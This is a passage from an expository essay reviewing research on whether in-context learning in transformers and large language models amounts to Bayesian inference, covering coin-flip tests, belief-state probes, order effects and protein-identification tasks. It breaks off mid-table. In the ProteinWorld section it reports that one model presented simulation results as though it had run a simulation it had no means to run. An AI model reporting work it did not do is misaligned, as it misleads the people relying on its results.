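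With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's errors on those tasks were close to the memorising predictor's, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers also gave the network more examples of each task without adding tasks. With up to about 16,000 tasks, this encouraged memorising, as one would expect. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and more examples made the network's forecasts even more like ridge regression.

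Because it generalised, the network had a higher loss on the training tasks than the memorising predictor, even though training was supposed to minimise that loss. Raventós and colleagues considered whether the network was just remembering many tasks imprecisely. To test this, they blurred each task in the memorising predictor's prior by whatever amount worked best on new tasks, but the network still outperformed the blurred predictor.

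They call the network's behaviour non-Bayesian and conclude that Bayesian inference on the training distribution can't fully explain in-context learning. This is correct if the prior has to be the distribution of tasks in the training data. But ridge regression is itself exact Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior over all possible tasks. If that prior is allowed, the network is doing nearly exact Bayesian inference, with a prior that covers more tasks than it saw in training.

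Both readings describe the same forecasts. The favourable one would mean little if researchers could choose the prior after seeing the results, because a suitable prior could then account for almost any error. Raventós and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating both predictors from the known source of the tasks. But the result complicates the idea that pretraining fits the prior to the data. Something about the network or its training must favour the broader prior, and this needs an explanation.

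### Fit and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a compromise. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it has to store every task, so it gets more complex as the number of tasks grows. The generalising predictor needs only a short formula. They treat training as if it were updating the odds between the two:

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. The researchers estimate each predictor's complexity from the compressed size of the code and data it needs. They have to fit α, γ and an exponent inside ΔK. The network's forecast should be an average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by these odds.

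Early in training, N is small and the complexity penalty dominates, so the network generalises. With more training, the better fit from memorising can outweigh the penalty, and the network starts to memorise. Adding tasks delays this change because it raises the penalty and usually reduces the benefit of memorising. Suppose α is 0.5, and doubling the number of tasks doubles ΔK and halves ΔL. The ratio ΔK/ΔL is then four times as large, so the network needs 4² = 16 times as much training before it switches.

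They tested the formula on regression, classification, and drawing balls from urns, which extends the coin example to more than two outcomes. With three fitted constants per setting, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including under conditions not used for fitting. For regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. The time before networks began to memorise grew faster than the number of tasks, as the formula implies, although the last two switching points did not follow the predicted curve. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller complexity penalty.

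In the urn experiments, even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. This contradicts Raventós and colleagues' claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to the generalising predictor. Raventós and colleagues extended some of their regression runs to two million steps and saw no reversal, but they could have missed a slow enough drift.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Given a preference for simple solutions, generalising can be the rational choice even when it fits the training data less well. Their formula's close fit is impressive, but it was easier to achieve than it might seem, because the researchers chose settings where two known predictors already explain most of the behaviour. They also fitted the formula to forecasts on the training tasks rather than on new ones. The odds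 in the formula express uncertainty about what the weights should implement, which is different from the network's uncertainty about which urn produced its input.

### A proof and its assumptions

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, start by splitting the expected squared error of any forecast into its squared distance from the Bayesian forecast, which they call the Bayes gap, and the posterior variance. After three heads and one tail, the posterior variance of the coin's bias is 2/63, or about 0.032, and no forecast can have a lower expected squared error. The plug-in forecast of 3/4 adds a Bayes gap of (3/4 − 2/3)², or about 0.007.

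This is true of any predictor. The harder part of Wakayama and Suzuki's paper shows that training makes the Bayes gap small. For N training prompts with p examples each, their bound on the gap has one term that shrinks as the network uses more features, one proportional to the number of features divided by p × N, and one proportional to 1/N. Lengthening the prompts doesn't reduce the last term, so it can't fully replace adding more prompts. The paper also shows that a few examples in a new prompt are enough to identify the general type of task, because uncertainty about the type falls exponentially as examples are added. After that, the error depends on how hard the task itself is. If the inputs in the new prompt have a different distribution from those in training, the bound on the Bayes gap grows in proportion to the difference.

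The proof covers a simplified transformer whose attention gives every example equal weight. It assumes a finite number of task types, bounded outputs, examples whose order doesn't matter, and training that finds the best weights the network allows. It also assumes that each training prompt comes with a freshly drawn task, so the choice between memorising and generalising, on which Raventós and colleagues differ from Wurgaft and colleagues, doesn't arise.

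### A triangle of possible beliefs

None of these results shows what happens inside a network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked inside transformers for belief states, meaning the probability an ideal observer assigns to each hidden state of the source.

One of their examples is a source that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and then starts again. A reader who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the next digit is 0. It was either the fixed 0, with probability 1/3, or a random digit that happened to be 0, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. So the reader should now be 2/3 confident that the fixed 1 comes next, and 1/3 confident that the fixed 0 does. If a 1 follows, only one possibility is left, and the next digit will be random. In general, the update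 is

new p(s′) ∝ Σ p(s) × p(token, s′ | s), summed over s

where s is the hidden state before the token and s′ the state after it.

The next digit has a 50% chance of being 0 both at the start and after 0, 1. But after 0, 1, the reader knows that the digit after next will be 0, while at the start its chance of being 0 was only 50%. A belief state can therefore contain information about the future that the next-token forecast leaves out.

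For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a source with three hidden states, each of which favours one of three tokens but can also produce the others. A belief state gives each hidden state a probability. Because the three probabilities add up to one, they correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The belief states for all possible texts from this source form a fractal inside the triangle, so a network is unlikely to match the pattern by accident.

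They first trained a transformer to predict the source's next token. Then they gave it every possible input and recorded the 64 numbers in its residual stream, the running record that each position carries through the layers. They also calculated the exact belief state for every input. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the 64 numbers, plus a constant, that best matched each of the three probabilities in the belief state.

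The resulting points reproduced the fractal closely. The match developed gradually during training, and it held when the researchers fitted the formula on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the formula mapped every input to the middle of the triangle, so linear regression doesn't produce a fractal from just any 64 numbers.

### What a linear probe leaves open

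The next-token forecasts for this source preserve much of the layout of the belief states, so a network that forecasts well would contain something like the fractal even if it tracked only those forecasts. A second source generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Many of its 36 belief states share a next-token forecast, so it can help show whether a network tracks the belief states or only the forecasts.

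Here the belief states appeared in the numbers from all layers taken together, but not in those from the final layer alone. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states well (R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and distances between next-token forecasts poorly (0.31). This is good evidence that the network represents more than its next-token forecast. It makes sense that the extra information disappears by the final layer, since predicting the next token no longer requires it.

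But as with the flight assistant, finding this information inside the network doesn't show that the network uses it. A probe also doesn't show how the network computed the belief state. Updating after each token would leave the same final pattern as a very different calculation that gives the same answer.

### How attention could do the updating

Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, but attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, processes all the earlier tokens at once. This is a reason to expect transformers to calculate differently. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a single-layer transformer calculates beliefs under this constraint, using the same family of three-state sources.

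They found that attention adds up separate corrections:

π + Σ [p(state now | token i) − π], summed over the earlier and current tokens i

Here π is the belief before reading any tokens. Each token contributes the change in belief it would justify if it were the only one. Older tokens are weaker evidence because the hidden state may have changed since they appeared. In the source examined most closely, the attention weight falls to 55% of its previous value with each step back, so a token five steps back gets about 5% of the weight of the current one.

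Adding each token's correction to the prior differs from applying Bayes' rule. Suppose two hidden states are equally likely at first, the state never changes, and each of two tokens alone would raise the probability of the same state from 0.5 to 0.8. Adding the two corrections gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, which isn't a valid probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 4 for each token, giving odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94.

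In the trained network, the pattern right after attention was a different fractal from the correct one, and its shape matched the formula. The correct pattern appeared only after the next component, a small network that processes each position separately. Piotrowski and colleagues also predicted the attention weights and the directions of the corrections in detail. Their analysis explains much more than a probe does, because it accounts for the intermediate steps, including how they deviate from Bayes' rule.

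*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* adds a test of whether the update carries over to new sources. Every sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states, so the network couldn't memorise any source. A header at the start of each sequence gave that model's probabilities. The network trained on sequences of 20 observations, and its error grew smoothly as the sequences lengthened to 50, which suggests that it learned a reusable procedure. However, the network was given the rules of each source and had to output probabilities for the hidden state directly, whereas a language model has to learn the rules and only predicts tokens.

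*Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) makes a more general proposal, deriving a correspondence between attention and belief propagation. Belief propagation estimates many unknown quantities together by passing messages between them about which values fit together, repeating this until the estimates settle. In the correspondence, each token position holds one unknown, and each layer is a round of messages. The derivation approximates the messages by simple curves around their peaks. It also uses a version of the algorithm in which every position stores its single most probable value, which is closer to a plug-in estimate than to a posterior predictive. The derivation shows what attention could compute, but finding out whether trained language models compute it would take experiments like those of Piotrowski and colleagues.

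### From artificial data to natural text

The small networks show that transformers can learn to produce posterior predictions in one pass, sometimes very accurately. Shai and colleagues found belief states in networks that had only ordinary next-token training, the same kind used for large language models. These results count against the objection that a next-token predictor can't, even in principle, keep track of a hidden situation.

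Large language models may approximate Bayesian updating less accurately on natural text than these small networks did in experiments. The researchers mostly tested networks on hypotheses that the training source could produce. When Xie and colleagues tried concepts from outside the training data, in-context learning failed. No one has a complete list of the situations behind natural text, and a prompt may describe one that no training document resembles. Approximation also got harder with more dimensions and components, which suggests it may be hard for language, although large language models have far more capacity than the networks in these experiments.

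It is also unclear which prior to expect from a language model. Raventós and colleagues note that nobody knows how to divide a text corpus into tasks, so it is impossible to say whether a corpus lies above or below a threshold like theirs. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula implies that larger networks should memorise more, but also that a network could keep generalising however long it trains if the training tasks are so numerous and varied that memorising hardly improves its forecasts. Language probably includes both tasks that favour generalising, such as summarising, which can be requested in endless ways, and tasks that favour memorising, such as naming the capital of Australia.

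Probes for belief states are hard to transfer to large language models because they require the correct belief state for every input. Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with topics in real documents. Researchers therefore study large language models mostly with prompts about simple situations, such as a series of coin flips, for which they can calculate the correct forecast.

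## Do large language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

When researchers show a large language model some coin flips, its forecast usually moves in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. This is hard to interpret, because the right amount depends on the model's prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) avoids this problem by testing a requirement that holds for any prior, as long as the order of the data doesn't matter.

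### The martingale property

Suppose a forecaster has seen n items and generates more from its own forecasts. The martingale property requires that for every value z and every number of steps k,

p(xₙ₊₁ = z | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ₊ₖ = z | x₁, …, xₙ)

The left side is the forecast for the next item. The right side is the forecast for the item k steps ahead, averaged over everything the forecaster might generate in between.

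Exchangeability implies this property. If order doesn't matter, swapping items n + 1 and n + k leaves the probability of every sequence unchanged. The first n items therefore have the same total probability with z in position n + 1 as with z in position n + k, and dividing both probabilities by p(x₁, …, xₙ) gives the equation. The result also follows from de Finetti's theorem, because all remaining items have the same distribution given w.

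Suppose a model forecasts heads with probability 2/3 after three heads and one tail, as a Bayesian would. It then generates the next flip itself and changes its forecast too much, to 0.9 after heads or 0.5 after tails. Its average forecast rises to 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.77, without any new data, when it should have stayed at 2/3. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination. They give the example of a drug company that has data from 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the model's average forecast shifts as it generates patients, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it generates that patient first or last.

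A forecaster can have the martingale property without treating the data as exchangeable. Suppose a forecaster's probability that a coin lands heads starts at 0.5 and, after each flip, moves a tenth of the way towards 1 for heads or 0 for tails. Its forecasts stay the same on average, but recent flips count for more than old ones. It gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.1114 and tails, heads, heads 0.1136, although exchangeability requires the two to be equal. Passing a test for the martingale property is therefore weaker evidence that a model treats the data as exchangeable than failing it is evidence that the model doesn't.

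### Coins, bell curves and patients

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. All of these models are now several generations old. The data were flips of coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, numbers from bell curves with a variance of one, and short text records of patients. Half the patients had a symptom, and 70% of those patients had a disease, compared with 30% of patients without the symptom.

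One check compared the average of the items a model generated early in a run with the average of those it generated later. Another tested whether generated items resembled their immediate neighbours more than distant ones, as they would if the model tended to copy its last output. The researchers compared both results with the range produced by a Bayesian forecaster generating runs of the same length. With this much data, the forecaster's prior hardly affected that range. In one coin experiment, replacing a uniform prior with one that strongly favoured tails changed it by only about 0.0001.

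They kept the runs short because even a rare error becomes likely over many items. If a model has a 1% chance of error on each item, the chance of at least one error is 22% in 25 items and 63% in 100.

With 50 real flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the Bayesian range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent with 100 generated flips. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 but worse than the larger GPT-3. Falck and colleagues think the two newer models may have done worse than GPT-3 because OpenAI had trained them to follow instructions.

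The models failed more clearly on the other data. Given 100 numbers from a bell curve centred on −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in runs of 50. On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian reference.

Falck and colleagues also checked whether the spread between a model's runs shrank as it received more real flips of a fair coin. For a Bayesian, this spread roughly halves each time the data quadruple. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came close to this rate. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips.

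### What a violation refutes

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They add that a model that violates the property does not follow "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning".

This last claim is too strong. By the chain rule, a model's next-token probabilities define a joint distribution over texts, and sampling from them conditions exactly on the prompt. A violation shows that the joint distribution isn't exchangeable, but the rules of probability don't require exchangeability.

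A perfect Bayesian can fail the martingale test, which requires the forecasts for the next symbol and the one after it to be equal. Corielli's source either alternates strictly between 0 and 1 or behaves like a fair coin. After 0, 1, 0, a perfect Bayesian gives alternation a probability of 0.8. It therefore gives the next symbol a 0.9 probability of being 1, but the symbol after that only 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The forecasts differ because one of its hypotheses is that the order of the symbols matters. Order matters in most text, so a model could reasonably give some probability to a pattern in a list of numbers.

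As with the choice of prior, this defence means little if researchers choose the hypotheses after seeing the results. It also doesn't help the drug company, which knows that the order of its patients is irrelevant and needs a model that ignores it. Falck and colleagues' results are good evidence that these models often didn't ignore order, though they don't rule out Bayesian inference with other hypotheses.

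### The price of an arbitrary order

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025, revised 2026), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues accept that transformers don't perform exact exchangeable inference. They argue that researchers should measure how much this deviation worsens predictions instead of treating it as a pass or a fail. Their measure is the model's extra log loss compared with a Bayesian forecaster. If the data come from the Bayesian forecaster's own distribution, the expected extra loss is the sum of the KL divergences from its forecasts to the model's at each step. A model can therefore violate exchangeability constantly and still predict almost as well as the Bayesian forecaster.

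They also split this cost into two parts. Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q_g the model's forecast after reading the examples in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's forecasts over all orders. Then

average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

J is the extra loss from using one arbitrary order instead of averaging over all of them. It is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

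Suppose the correct forecast is a 0.6 probability of heads, and the model forecasts 0.5 after reading the flips in one order and 0.7 after reading them in another. The average forecast is correct, so the first term on the right is zero. But for a user who gets one of the two orders at random, the expected log loss is about 0.03 bits higher than it would be with the correct forecast. This model would be Bayesian only when its forecasts are averaged over the two orders.

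Chlon and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba released in 2024. After 256 coin flips, the extra loss on the next flip was 0.020 bits for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. With four possible outcomes instead of two, the extra losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. For comparison, even someone who knows that a coin is fair has a loss of one bit per flip when predicting it.

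These figures come from forecasts that the researchers adjusted by mixing in 1% of a uniform distribution, so neither side of the coin could get a probability below 0.5%. This floor prevents infinite penalties but can hide overconfidence. If tails has a true probability of 1% and a model gives it one in a million, the extra loss is 0.12 bits without the floor and 0.003 bits with it. Chlon and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted forecasts aren't evidence about the model's own probabilities.

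The low loss after 256 flips also doesn't show that the model is Bayesian rather than a plug-in predictor, because the two forecasts nearly coincide with that much data. (The Bayesian reference here adds half a head and half a tail to the counts.)

Comparisons after a few examples are more informative. After four flips, the smaller model's forecasts, averaged over orders, diverged by 0.011 bits from the Bayesian forecasts and by about 0.145 bits from the plug-in ones. (These divergences run from the model to the reference, the opposite direction from the earlier ones.) With four possible outcomes, the figures were 0.12 and 0.88 bits. By 256 examples, the two divergences were nearly equal.

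Much of the plug-in's disadvantage must come from outcomes that haven't appeared yet, since it would give them zero probability without the floor. The models leave some probability for unseen outcomes, as a Bayesian would. But adding one to every count also does this, and the models' forecasts were almost as close to that rule as to the Bayesian reference. This doesn't count against the Bayesian account, because the rule is the posterior predictive for a uniform prior, but the experiment provides little evidence about which prior the models use.

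The models did worse on numbers that follow a noisy straight line. After four pairs of numbers, the smaller model's forecast of the next digit was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the plug-in one in 95% of cases. But it diverged from the Bayesian forecast by 0.77 bits on average, compared with 1.43 bits from the plug-in one, so the model was far from exact inference.

To find the cause of the order effects, Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers on coin flips, with and without information about position. In the transformers without it, reordering the flips made no difference beyond rounding error. In another experiment, they copied a small part of the 7-billion-weight model's internal state from a prompt with one count of heads into a prompt with a different count. This restored more than 85% of the difference between the two forecasts, while copying random parts of the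 same size had almost no effect. This supports the strong claim better than a read-out alone, though only for a running count.

The order of the material in a prompt can matter more in tasks other than coin flips. When the prompts contained retrieved documents, averaging over orders lowered the loss by about 0.10 natural-log units per token for Qwen2.5, but by only 0.01 for a Llama model of similar size. On a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples barely lowered the loss.

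The two groups' results are compatible, because Chlon and colleagues scored forecasts on prompts they supplied, while Falck and colleagues had models continue from their own output. If the extra loss stayed at 0.020 bits per flip, it would total 2 bits over 100 flips. Under the inequality used earlier for long texts, some kinds of run could then be up to 83 percentage points more common in generated data than in real data. A model can forecast each real flip well and still produce long runs that drift, which is a problem for anyone using those runs as posterior samples.

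### Favourite authors

Coin flips don't show whether a model updates sensibly on what people say. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used everyday statements. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers measured a model's probability for each name with and without the evidence. In separate prompts, they measured the probability of the evidence after each name. By Bayes' rule,

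log posterior odds − log prior odds = log [p(evidence | Austen) / p(evidence | Shakespeare)]

The chain rule doesn't guarantee that a model's probabilities will satisfy Bayes' rule. A text that gives the evidence before the author's name is different from one that gives the name first. A model conditions exactly on each text, but its probabilities for the two orders can still be inconsistent.

Imran and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two sides of the equation over 6,460 comparisons and called it the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. They tested base models from five families. The coefficient rose from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion weights to 0.74 for a Qwen2.5 model with 15 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated closely with the logarithm of the number of weights (r = 0.91).

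Every model updated too little on average, which is compatible with a high correlation. For the Qwen model, the average change in log odds was 0.48 times what Bayes' rule required. At that rate, evidence that should multiply the odds by eight multiplies them by about 2.7. The same model's odds moved in the wrong direction in 24% of comparisons. Imran and colleagues don't know why all the models under-updated, but they found the shortfall was related to how improbable the evidence sentences were. Some of the shortfall could be an artefact, since random errors in the right side of the equation would make the updates look smaller relative to it.

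On a poster about the work, Imran and colleagues say that their results are hard to reconcile with the view of language models as "stochastic parrots" and suggest that larger models form more coherent models of the world. The results show greater consistency in larger models, but a model that had only learned which names and phrases go together could also score well, because such associations work in both directions. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that the probability a model assigns to a phrase may be a poor measure of the beliefs that guide its actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends their coefficient to beliefs that a model states in words and beliefs that a linear probe reads from its internal state.

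### Examples and steering

Models also appear to give less weight to evidence than Bayes' rule requires when a prompt contains many similar examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how many examples it takes to change a model's behaviour. In their main tasks, the examples answer yes-or-no questions as a narcissist or a moral nihilist might, and the researchers measured whether Llama 3.1 8B answered the next question the same way. In another task, the examples label the sentiment of financial news with the words for positive, negative and neutral swapped, so the model can follow either the usual meanings or the new ones.

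They combined the examples with activation steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the numbers inside the network while it runs. To find the pattern for a persona, they subtracted the network's average internal state on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set. They described the combined effect with the formula

log odds of the persona = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and b is the log odds before either. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's average behaviour. Under Bayes' rule, evidence from independent examples grows in proportion to N, so α would be 0. A positive α means each new example counts for less than the one before, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for training.

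Suppose b is −4, γ is 0.5 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after 64 examples, because 0.5 × √64 = 4. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, this happens after 16 examples. A small change in steering can therefore change behaviour suddenly when the model is near this threshold.

For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas. It also predicted the number of examples at which behaviour would switch, with a correlation of 0.97. These are impressive results for a formula with four fitted numbers, but the model always chose between two options, and the formula fits averages better than individual responses. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and for some models it had no clear effect. Very strong steering also didn't have the effects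 the formula predicted.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior and examples as evidence. But steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds, which could equally represent one extra piece of evidence. The experiments support the narrower claim that the effects of steering and examples add in log odds, as separate contributions would under Bayes' rule.

### Bets against a model

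Researchers can ask a model to state its beliefs instead of reading them from token probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) began by testing whether such statements could come from any single set of beliefs. They used Dutch books, which are combinations of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date. In a separate conversation, it gave an 88% probability that China would not. Someone who treated both figures as fair prices would pay 1.23 for two bets that together always return 1.

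The researchers also checked whether a model ever rated an event as more probable than a broader event that includes it, and whether its probabilities changed when they reworded a question. They tested Gemini and two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, on most types of question most models failed more than half the time. Gemini's failure rate fell to 10% and Gemma's to one case in 30 when all the related questions came in one conversation.

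The failure rates are high partly because the test was strict. The researchers counted even small inconsistencies, and they sampled the answers with some randomness, so the same question could get different numbers. At least one pair of supposedly equivalent questions also differed in meaning, since a court can block a rule without striking it down. Still, Filbry and colleagues argue plausibly that the models lack a set of beliefs that persists between conversations. Within one conversation, a model can see its earlier answers and make the next one fit.

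### Twenty Questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues then had models play Twenty Questions, in which the player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, they asked the model how well each animal on its list fitted all the questions and answers so far, and rescaled these scores into a posterior. They calculated the posterior that Bayes' rule requires by asking the model about one animal and one question at a time and multiplying the resulting probabilities.

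Suppose only a dolphin and an otter are left. The model scores the two answers so far separately, giving them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 if the animal is a dolphin and 0.6 and 0.5 if it is an otter. The products are 0.72 and 0.30, so the dolphin's posterior should be 0.71. If the model's scores for the whole record instead put the dolphin at 0.9, its probabilities are inconsistent. This tests only consistency, because the model can be wrong about whether otters swim and still pass.

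Their second task, ProteinWorld, has correct answers that don't depend on the model's opinions. A program generates eight types of protein with eight measurable attributes, six experiments and a full set of probability distributions. The prompt contains all of this, and the model must state the probability of each type as it chooses experiments and receives results.

Without written reasoning, all five open models had posteriors that diverged substantially from the Bayesian ones after a few questions or experiments, in both tasks. These errors also led the models to choose worse questions and experiments. By the end, a Bayesian player that picked its own questions or experiments gave the right answer, on average, at least 30 percentage points more probability than any of the models.

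One small ProteinWorld example has four types of protein, each equally likely at first. An experiment measures an attribute as −1.466. The probability density of this result is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. Xylocorein's posterior probability is therefore 0.354/0.366, or 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B correctly picked Xylocorein as the most likely but gave it a probability of only 0.643. When it could write out its reasoning first, it calculated each density, applied Bayes' rule and got 0.967.

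Reasoning helped all three models that supported it. In ProteinWorld, their posteriors became nearly exact, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian player. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or calculations that ran out of space. The models often kept rechecking a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

In Twenty Questions, the same Gemma model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This improvement is harder to interpret because the researchers measured beliefs from token probabilities when the models didn't use reasoning, but from stated numbers when they did. The change in measurement may account for some of the difference.

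### When the integral has no formula

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another and the experiments are noisy. The probability of a result is then an average over all possible attribute values, and no simple formula gives it. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on this version. In a small example with four proteins and two experiments, they compared its answers with a posterior they had calculated by simulation:

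| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini identified that it couldn't calculate the average by hand and correctly proposed simulating it with random draws. It had no way to run a simulation, but it reported results as if it had run one. Gemma 4 31B identified that it couldn't run code and tried to approximate the answer by hand instead.

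When told not to simulate, Gemini also approximated the calculation, largely by treating each attribute as if it always had its average value. This plug-in shortcut led Gemini to rule out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being correct. Under Bayes' rule, no later experiment can raise a hypothesis's probability from zero, so this kind of error is especially damaging early in an investigation.

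Given access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. Its answers differed from the reference by no more than sampling noise could explain. It identified proteins as well as the Bayesian player did across all 40 runs.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that recent models may no longer need outside software to manage their beliefs. They rebuilt BED-LLM, a system that uses the model only to estimate the probability of one answer given one animal and does the rest of the calculation itself. Three reasoning models did about as well at Twenty Questions without BED-LLM. The comparison measured how often the models identified the animal, so it doesn't show that their posteriors were equally accurate.

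### Implicit and explicit updating

The experiments in this section concern two abilities, implicit and explicit updating. When a model reads some coin flips and gives heads a probability of 2/3 as the next token, any updating is implicit, because it happens as the network calculates the next-token distribution, without any text that mentions a bias or a prior. A model updates explicitly when it writes out the hypotheses, the likelihood of each and the normalisation.

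Evidence that a model can do explicit Bayesian calculations isn't necessarily evidence that it updates implicitly. Gemma's correct posterior for Xylocorein shows that it can carry out a Bayesian calculation in writing, but not that the probabilities of the tokens in that calculation average over the situations behind the prompt. The failures in ProteinWorld without reasoning also don't refute implicit updating. The model had to state several precise probabilities with no room for intermediate steps, which differs from forecasting the next measurement. A network could make good forecasts without being able to report the posterior behind them.

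The Bayesian account of generation is mainly about implicit updating, so the results from Falck et al. and Chlon et al. are more directly relevant to it than those from ProteinWorld. But explicit reasoning also changes what a model generates next, because the calculation becomes part of the context. After Gemma has written that Xylocorein has a probability of 0.967, it only has to copy that number to give an accurate final answer.

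Explicit updating also requires a prior and likelihoods. ProteinWorld supplies all of these in the prompt, but most questions don't. A model reasoning through the misspelled question about Australia would have to estimate how many times more likely a careless author is than a careful one to make that mistake. If it estimates 40 instead of 4, it will calculate a 94% probability that the author is careless instead of 63%, even if its arithmetic is correct.

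## What changes when the weights themselves are uncertain?

When a model misjudges how strongly a misspelling points to a careless author, the error comes from its weights. With the training data as evidence, Bayes' rule gives each possible setting of the weights a posterior probability:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

Nobody can calculate this posterior for a large network, so researchers approximate it with a handful of networks. Often they train the same network several times from different random starting weights and treat the resulting networks, called an ensemble, as equally probable.

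### Four ways to generate

Even with a perfect posterior over weights, there is more than one way to generate a text:

1. One fixed θ: use the same weights for every text, as ordinary language models do.
2. One draw per text: draw θ from p(θ | D), write the whole text with it, and draw again for the next text.
3. Updated averaging: average the next-token forecasts of all the settings. After each token, raise the probability of the settings that predicted it well and lower the rest.
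4. Averaging afresh: average the forecasts at every token using the original p(θ | D), whatever the text says so far.

Let x be the prompt and y₁, …, y_T the tokens of the generated text. One draw per text and updated averaging both give the text the probability

∫ [p(y₁ | x, θ) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁, θ)] p(θ | D) dθ

Drawing one network per text gives the same distribution over texts as averaging all the networks' predictions, with the networks' probabilities updated after each token. The reason is the same as for a coin of unknown bias, where drawing the bias once and then flipping gives the same distribution of runs as forecasting one flip at a time and updating after each. Drawing one network takes less computation, because averaging runs every network at every token.

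Averaging afresh gives the text a different probability:

∫ p(y₁ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ × … × ∫ p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This is equivalent to drawing new weights for every token. It makes the same mistake as the forecaster who used 2/3 for both of the next two flips and ignored the result of the first.

### A birth and a prize

Suppose two equally probable models, A and B, each write a short biography of a scientist. Model A gives a probability of 0.9 to a birth in 1931 and 0.1 to 1951, and 0.9 to a prize in 1970 and 0.1 to 1990. Model B reverses these probabilities. Within each model, the birth and prize years are independent.

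The most probable dates under each model make the scientist 39 at the time of the prize. A birth in 1951 and a prize in 1970 would make the scientist 19, which is much less plausible. Model A gives this pair a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 and model B gives it 0.9 × 0.1, so drawing one model per text produces it with probability 0.09.

Updated averaging gives the same result through a different calculation. The first date is 1951 with probability 0.5. Once the text contains 1951, the probability of model B rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of a prize in 1970 becomes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The pair therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. Averaging afresh still gives 1970 a probability of 0.5 when the text already contains 1951, so the pair has probability 0.25.

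| Birth, prize | Model A only | One draw per text, or updated averaging | Averaging afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
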